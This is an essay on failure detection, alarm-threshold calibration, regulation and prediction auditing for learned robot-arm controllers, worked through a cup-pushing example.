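*SAFE* (2025) trained detectors on successful and failed runs of OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On unseen simulated tasks, the better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. On unseen tasks with a real arm, no method it tested exceeded 0.64.

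SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal movements at the beginning. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead marked the moment when each run went wrong, and trained on these marks for only 15 per cent of the runs from familiar tasks. For π0 on unseen tasks, this raised the AUROC for classifying individual moments from 0.77 to 0.91, but it did not improve the results for OpenVLA. At the most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average failure, but this doesn't show how many individual alarms came in time.

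Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measure the share of failed runs with an alarm at or before the failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. Gemini, a general-purpose model, determined the failure times from video. Their detector trains only on the part of a failed run that precedes the failure. By this measure, it caught 39 per cent of failures on simulated tasks that required an unfamiliar skill, compared with 30 per cent for SAFE. On unseen tasks with a real arm, the figures were 26 and 25 per cent. Even these modest rates include alarms at the moment of failure, when it may be too late to stop the robot.

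Other detectors need no examples of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines unusual activations with disagreement between successive chunks of actions. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task-progress probe on π0.5 to raise an alarm when progress falls behind schedule. If successful pushes take 10 seconds on average, 40 per cent of the task should remain after 6 seconds. If the probe's estimate is 70 per cent remaining, the score is the difference, 0.3. This detector's AUROC was 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks.

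A robot arm can stay on schedule while doing the wrong task, so checking its progress against a schedule won't catch that error. An earlier progress probe's output barely changed when the instruction named a different object. In Podolinsky and colleagues' largest set of simulated runs, 37 per cent of failures involved acting on the wrong object.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from successful runs that played no part in training. In the simplest version, the tester records the highest score in each of n such runs and sorts these n numbers. To keep false alarms to a rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest, where

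k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 19 runs and a rate of 10 per cent, k is 18. The highest score of a new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only from the top two places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent. With only eight runs, k would be 9, and no finite threshold could provide the guarantee.

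The new run is equally likely to take any place only if the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that changing their order would not change the probability of the results. Runs drawn at random from the same tasks, with the same controller and in the same conditions, are exchangeable. A run on a wet table is not exchangeable with 19 calibration runs on a dry one. SAFE uses a threshold that varies during a run, but it needs the same assumption. It exceeded the intended false-alarm rate in three of five benchmarks when its threshold was set on familiar tasks and tested on new ones.

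The guarantee also says nothing about missed failures, and a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore use a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration runs support both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum rate of early detection, with 90 per cent confidence. They applied it and two conformal methods to their own detector, with 14 different divisions of the simulated tasks. These are the average results for a false-alarm target of 20 per cent:

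| Method | Threshold found | False alarms, familiar tasks | Early detection, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Early detection, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Conformal, varying | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 54.4% | 30.7% | 47.0% |
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |

On familiar tasks, the constant conformal threshold exceeded the target in 6 of the 14 cases. Podolinsky and colleagues regard this as a false sense of safety, but it doesn't break the guarantee, which applies to the average over many calibration sets. The rise to 37.2 per cent on new tasks is more serious. Learn-then-Test stayed below the target on average, but it found no acceptable threshold in half the cases and gave no early warning of 63 per cent of failures on new tasks. When it finds no threshold, the developer still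 learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

One remedy is to calibrate on a wider range of conditions, though this requires guessing which changes the robot will meet. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. On a real arm, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. These areas cover only the false-alarm rates that the tested thresholds reached, so they aren't comparable with the other AUROCs.

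An alarm is more likely to be false when the robot rarely fails. More than half of the runs in Podolinsky and colleagues' calibration sets were failures. Suppose instead that an arm fails only once in 100 tasks, and its detector has the Learn-then-Test rates for familiar tasks. It would produce about 0.58 early warnings and 10.3 false alarms per 100 tasks, or roughly 18 false alarms for every early warning. People responding to these alarms may well start to ignore them.

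### What run-time checks miss

Some errors become visible only on contact. A cup that has tipped past its balance point can land in well under half a second, and Podolinsky and colleagues' detector updates every 0.4 seconds in simulation, so the cup could fall between two updates. More frequent checks would help mainly with slower errors, such as a cup drifting sideways.

A confident but wrong model gives no warning before the push. For instance, a model trained without data on rubber mats may still rate the 7-centimetre push as safe. The predicted image looks normal, and there is no real outcome yet to compare it with. Generating several futures doesn't help if the cup stays upright in all of them. Replanning may not help either. If the cup rocks and settles, the verifier may detect a mismatch, but a planner that still underestimates friction could choose the same push again.

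Run-time checks also cover only the actions the robot executes. If the model wrongly predicts that a useful push will tip the cup, the planner avoids that push, and the robot never collects the observation that would correct the error. The predictor in World-Coherent Decoding has a similar gap, because it learns only from the candidate the robot executed.

Once a robot abandons a plan, nobody can observe whether the plan would have worked. Wang and colleagues could estimate how often the verifier was right to interrupt only because a simulator let them repeat the same situations without it. When the verifier called for a new plan, the matched run without it succeeded in 22 per cent of cases.

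## What an audit should require

An *audit* here means a documented check of stated claims against evidence by someone able to find the claims false. A suitable claim is one that test results could clearly contradict, such as "The cup falls in at most 3 per cent of the pushes that the model rates as safe", which enough falls would refute. "The controller understands pushing" is unsuitable because no result would clearly contradict it. The auditor needs access to the predictions and no stake in the result. The auditor must also be free to order any test push, because a robot that checks its own predictions never tests the pushes it avoids.

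An explanation gives a reason for one of the robot's movements, and people may find it convincing even if nobody has tested it. A performance test measures only how often the robot does its job. Cosmos Policy did its tasks well but predicted the results of altered actions no better than chance, so it would have passed a performance test and failed an audit of those predictions.

### What the rules ask for

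Six rules and standards are relevant to a robot like the arm:

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025, industrial robots | Published, voluntary | Hazards, stops, limits on speed and force |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively | In development | Hazards, including falls |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Hazards, behaviour, records |
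| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, documentation, records |
| IEEE 7001, autonomous systems | Published, voluntary | Transparency to users, investigators and others |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Published, advisory | Methods for managing risk |

None of them explicitly requires anyone to check what a controller predicts.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes test methods for an arm's stopping distance and the force it can exert. These tests measure the machine itself, regardless of what its controller predicts. The standard is written for workplaces closed to the public. According to ISO's *Robotics* (2025), its scope excludes medical and household robots, so it doesn't cover an arm that clears cups in someone's kitchen. ISO 25785-1 separately covers robots that balance actively, which can fall over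 if a safety system cuts their power.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies more directly to the controller. It replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). Annex III (EUR-Lex) sets special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. An arm could report that it will push the cup towards the mark without reporting whether its model predicts that the cup will slide or fall. People could also dispute whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving under this wording.

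The AI Act covers learned systems in more detail, but its rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment also on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempted machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the added requirements must reflect the Act's obligations on risk management, data, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

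IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers may rely on standards for the AI Act until specific standards for AI in machinery exist. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, and it concerns quality management. The coming rules could require accurate predictions, since the Act addresses the risk of poor accuracy. A manufacturer might still meet them by showing only that the robot's movements are accurate.

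IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups of people. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask what the robot would do in a given situation, but the answer need not include the result the robot predicts. The technical report from ISO and IEC discusses both AI in safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled machines, but it contains no requirements.

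### Recording what the robot expected

After an accident, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the robot made a wrong prediction, did not use its prediction, or made none, unless it kept a record. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to a flight recorder, to log sensor data and relevant internal states.

The Machinery Regulation will require some machines to record data on safety-related decisions made by software that performs a safety function, and to keep the data for a year. If a separate system stops the arm when a person approaches, the record might cover that system but none of the planner's predictions about the cup. The AI Act's logging rule, reproduced by Better Regulation, covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't mention predictions either.

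The EU regulation on event data recorders in cars and vans doesn't require a recorder to store data that the vehicle has no system or sensor to provide. A similar rule for robots wouldn't require a vision-language-action (VLA) model to produce predictions if it doesn't already output them.

A useful record for a planner would contain the images before and after each movement, the candidate actions and their scores, the command sent to the motors and the software version. For V-JEPA 2-AC, storing the predicted latents for 8,000 candidates would take about 11.5 gigabytes per movement, because each latent has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers at four bytes each. The candidate actions and their scores would take only about a quarter of a megabyte, and an investigator with the same images, arm positions and weights could recompute the latents from those actions.

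### Matching the evidence to the claim

Gaggar and colleagues propose *counterfactual auditing*, which compares the outcomes a model predicts for different actions without making the robot perform them. For example, an auditor investigating why the arm pushed at 3 centimetres might find that its model predicted a fall at 9 centimetres. In their view, people must be able to interpret the predictions, and the robot must be able to carry out the alternative actions. They consider a VLA's written reasoning interpretable but unreliable as a prediction of physical change.

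The method depends on an accurate world model, so an audit has to test the model's accuracy first. The action-perturbation metric does this, but only in simulation. Even an accurate model explains the arm's choice only if the controller used the model to make that choice.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, surveyed the evidence that developers offer for their models. Some papers make a stronger claim than their tests can support, for example by treating realistic video as evidence that a model is useful for control. Yu and colleagues arrange the possible evidence on eight levels:

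| Level | What the test examines |
|---|---|
| L0 | Whether the video looks realistic |
| L1 | Whether the prediction matches recorded futures |
| L2 | Whether it fits the instruction and the scene |
| L3 | Whether it obeys basic physics |
| L4 | Whether changing the action changes the prediction correctly |
| L5 | Whether the model predicts success, reward or value |
| L6 | Whether it ranks controllers in the right order |
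| L7 | Whether using it improves decisions |

They regard L4 as the first level that clearly separates a model for making decisions from a video predictor, and recommend that good results on L0 to L3 never compensate for failures at higher levels. L7 is the most direct evidence of usefulness, but it also depends on the planner, the rewards and the training data, so a good result there doesn't show that the model's predictions are right.

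Their survey includes roughly forty works that probably make claims about decisions. Only about a dozen tested the ranking of controllers. Essentially none measured the *exploitability gap*:

XGap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂).

Here π̂ is a policy or plan found by optimising inside the model, Ĵ is the return the model predicts for it, and J is its real return. Suppose a planner finds 20 pushes for which the model predicts an average success rate of 95 per cent, but only 12 work. The gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A test on randomly chosen pushes could miss it.

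Yu and colleagues also want developers to state a model's tasks, controller type, action format, time horizon and intended use in a *decision contract*. The contract lets an auditor choose tests that suit the developer's claim. A model accurate enough for telling good controllers from poor ones may still be too inaccurate for planning a push.

For real robots, they suggest three tests as a minimum:

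1. Try different actions from matched starting positions and compare their predicted and real effects.
2. Compare predicted and real success for three to five controllers of clearly different strength.
3. Execute the plans that the model rates highest.

They acknowledge that this is weaker than their full protocol, because a few trials of top-rated plans can reveal exploitation but can't rule it out. They also warn that when software infers actions from human video, a test measures the whole pipeline, so a bad score could be due to the inferred actions.

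### Checking the action format first

Even recorded robot actions can reach a model in the wrong form. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, examined Navigation World Models (NWM), which predicts what a moving robot's camera will show. NWM's code for testing predictions prepared actions differently from its training code in three ways:

- *Reference frame.* Training described each chunk of movement relative to the robot's heading at the start of that chunk, but the test code used the heading at the start of the first chunk. After a left turn of 90 degrees, driving forwards therefore reached the model as driving left.
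- *Offset.* Training subtracted a constant from the forward movement in every chunk. The test code subtracted it only in the first.
- *Angle.* Training kept each change of heading between −180 and 180 degrees. In the test code, the change could jump by a full turn when the robot's total rotation passed 180 degrees.

Correcting all three without retraining NWM reduced its average error by 42 per cent, from 0.240 to 0.139, on a learned measure of visual difference. On that measure, the rival model EgoWM had a lower error than NWM before the correction but a higher one afterwards. Correcting only the offset made NWM's predictions worse, so an auditor has to check the whole format before changing any part of it. A test of a single chunk would have missed the mismatch, because the two formats agree on the first chunk.

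These mismatches made NWM look less accurate than it was, but they didn't affect its published planning results, because its planning code prepares actions correctly. In simulated navigation, correcting them did not measurably improve decisions.

Apon and colleagues built a tool, ActRosetta, that gives the training and test code the same short paths and compares the results. Standing still reveals an offset, straight movements reveal swapped axes, and turns reveal the reference frame. For the cup-pushing arm, an auditor could use no movement, a lift, a forward push and a turn of the wrist, then a sequence several chunks long. The check should include timing, which was the fault in the ANYmal code. A lower error alone doesn't show that the format is right. For example, doubling the commanded distance reduced the error in a small test on DrivingWorld, a driving model.

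An audit needs claims that a test can show to be false. Before ActRosetta's final test, Apon and colleagues also set a target for it to identify the differences exactly in at least 95 per cent of the pairs of programs that differed. ActRosetta did so for 73 of 91 pairs, or 80 per cent, and they reported that it had missed the target.

Nobody knows how common harmful mismatches are. In their last batch of 24 code repositories, Apon and colleagues found one with a mismatch that might affect a model's evaluation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share of such repositories is 0.1 to 21.1 per cent.

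### A worked audit of the cup-pushing arm

The audit below combines published methods, but no standard or paper prescribes it in this form, and its numerical limits are examples. The arm uses a planner whose learned model estimates the probability that each push will tip the cup. The model rates a push as safe if this probability is at most 2 per cent.

| Item | What the audit specifies |
|---|---|
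| Claims | Pushes rated safe tip the cup at most 3% of the time. For riskier pushes, the predicted rate of falls is within 10 percentage points of the measured rate. The arm uses these predictions to choose. |
| Access | A frozen copy of the controller, all the planner's predictions, the code that prepares actions, and the physical arm |
| Extraction | Record the predicted chance of a fall before each test push |
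| Evidence of use | Raise the predicted chance of a fall for one push. The arm should avoid that push if the cup has to stand and prefer it if the cup has to end on its side. |
| Test actions | 300 random pushes rated safe, 100 pushes at 9 cm, 100 random pushes that the planner rejected, and the 20 pushes it rates highest after a long search |
| Tolerance | At most 3 falls in the 300 and 1 in the 20. For each group of 100, the average prediction is within 10 points of the measured rate. |
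| Domain of validity | This arm, fingertip and cup, on dry laminate with a friction coefficient of 0.25 to 0.35, for pushes at 2 to 11 cm |
| Re-audit | After any change to the weights, action code, camera, fingertip or motors, before use with a new cup or surface, or if falls in use exceed the claimed rate |

The developer should commit to the claims and hand over the frozen controller before learning which pushes the auditor will use. The auditor then checks the action format, because a model that receives heights in centimetres instead of metres would fail every later test for the wrong reason. The test takes 520 pushes, or just under nine hours at one push a minute, including the time to put the cup back.

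Each group of pushes tests for a different error. A model that predicts every push is safe could pass on low pushes, but it would fail at 9 centimetres, where the cup falls 30 per cent of the time. The rejected pushes test for the opposite error, predicting that useful pushes will tip the cup. The 20 top-rated pushes test whether the planner exploits errors in the model. The auditor must keep them separate from the 300 because the planner's search selected them.

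Other controllers require different access:

| Controller | How to obtain predictions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned, private weights | Choices between goals | The controller may not understand the goals |
| Q-values available | P-learning | The extraction may supply part of the model |
| VLA | Probes and forced actions | The probe may learn the physics itself |
| WAM | Generated video or activations | The actions may not depend on the prediction |

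If these methods find no prediction, the auditor should report that result and test the robot's behaviour. The claim hasn't passed.

### How many pushes are enough

If each push tips the cup with probability p, the chance of no falls in n independent pushes is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 pushes without a fall, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 1 per cent.

The worked audit allows three falls because allowing none would reject most good arms. A push at 3 centimetres tips the cup one time in a hundred, so 300 such pushes would include at least one fall 95 per cent of the time. Three falls in 300 put the upper limit on the rate at 2.6 per cent, which is below the 3 per cent in the claim, but a fourth would put it slightly above. Even under this rule, an arm with a true rate of 1 per cent passes only 65 per cent of the time. With 600 pushes and up to ten falls allowed, it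 would pass 96 per cent of the time, with the same protection against a bad arm.

For the marginal pushes, the auditor needs to estimate how often the cup tips. If 30 of 100 pushes at 9 centimetres tip it, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many pushes.

These figures assume that the pushes are independent samples of the conditions in the claim. Suppose an auditor makes 30 pushes on each of ten tables, and the model is either right or wrong about each table. The 300 pushes then amount to only ten independent tests. If the model is right about all ten tables, the auditor can conclude only that it would be wrong about less than about 26 per cent of such tables. Pushes on dry tables give no estimate for wet ones, however many the arm makes.

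### Whether behavioural tests and physical safeguards are enough

A safety engineer could object that much of this is unnecessary. Robots hurt people through what they do, so it may be enough to test their behaviour and limit the harm they can cause. An arm that moves slowly, exerts little force and stops when someone approaches may be safe to stand beside even if it predicts nothing. Engineers can measure these limits directly and enforce them with a safety system separate from the learned controller. Extracting predictions is less certain, because a probe may compute a prediction itself instead of reading it from the network, and an edit to the activations may disrupt the network instead of changing a prediction. An audit based on these methods could create unjustified confidence.

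Limits on force, speed and movement can contain some hazards, and they should come first. But a gentle push within those limits can still tip boiling water over someone or knock a glass off a table.

Behavioural tests can catch accidents only in the situations that the tester tries. Suppose two robot arms pass 1,000 trials by making only low pushes. One predicts that high pushes tip cups, while the other merely copies its demonstrators. Later, someone leaves a box on the table that blocks every push below 8 centimetres. The first arm can predict that a higher push would tip the cup and stop, but the second has no prediction that would stop it. An audit of the arms' predictions and how they use them could have distinguished the two in advance, even if the tester had never thought of blocking the low pushes.

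Auditing predictions is most justified when a developer relies on them to show safety, for example by arguing that the arm is safe because its planner rejects pushes that would tip the cup. If the developer relies on a cage or a force limit instead, the auditor should check that. For a controller like Fast-WAM, whose actions hardly depend on the information it encodes about the future, even perfect predictions would be little evidence of safety.
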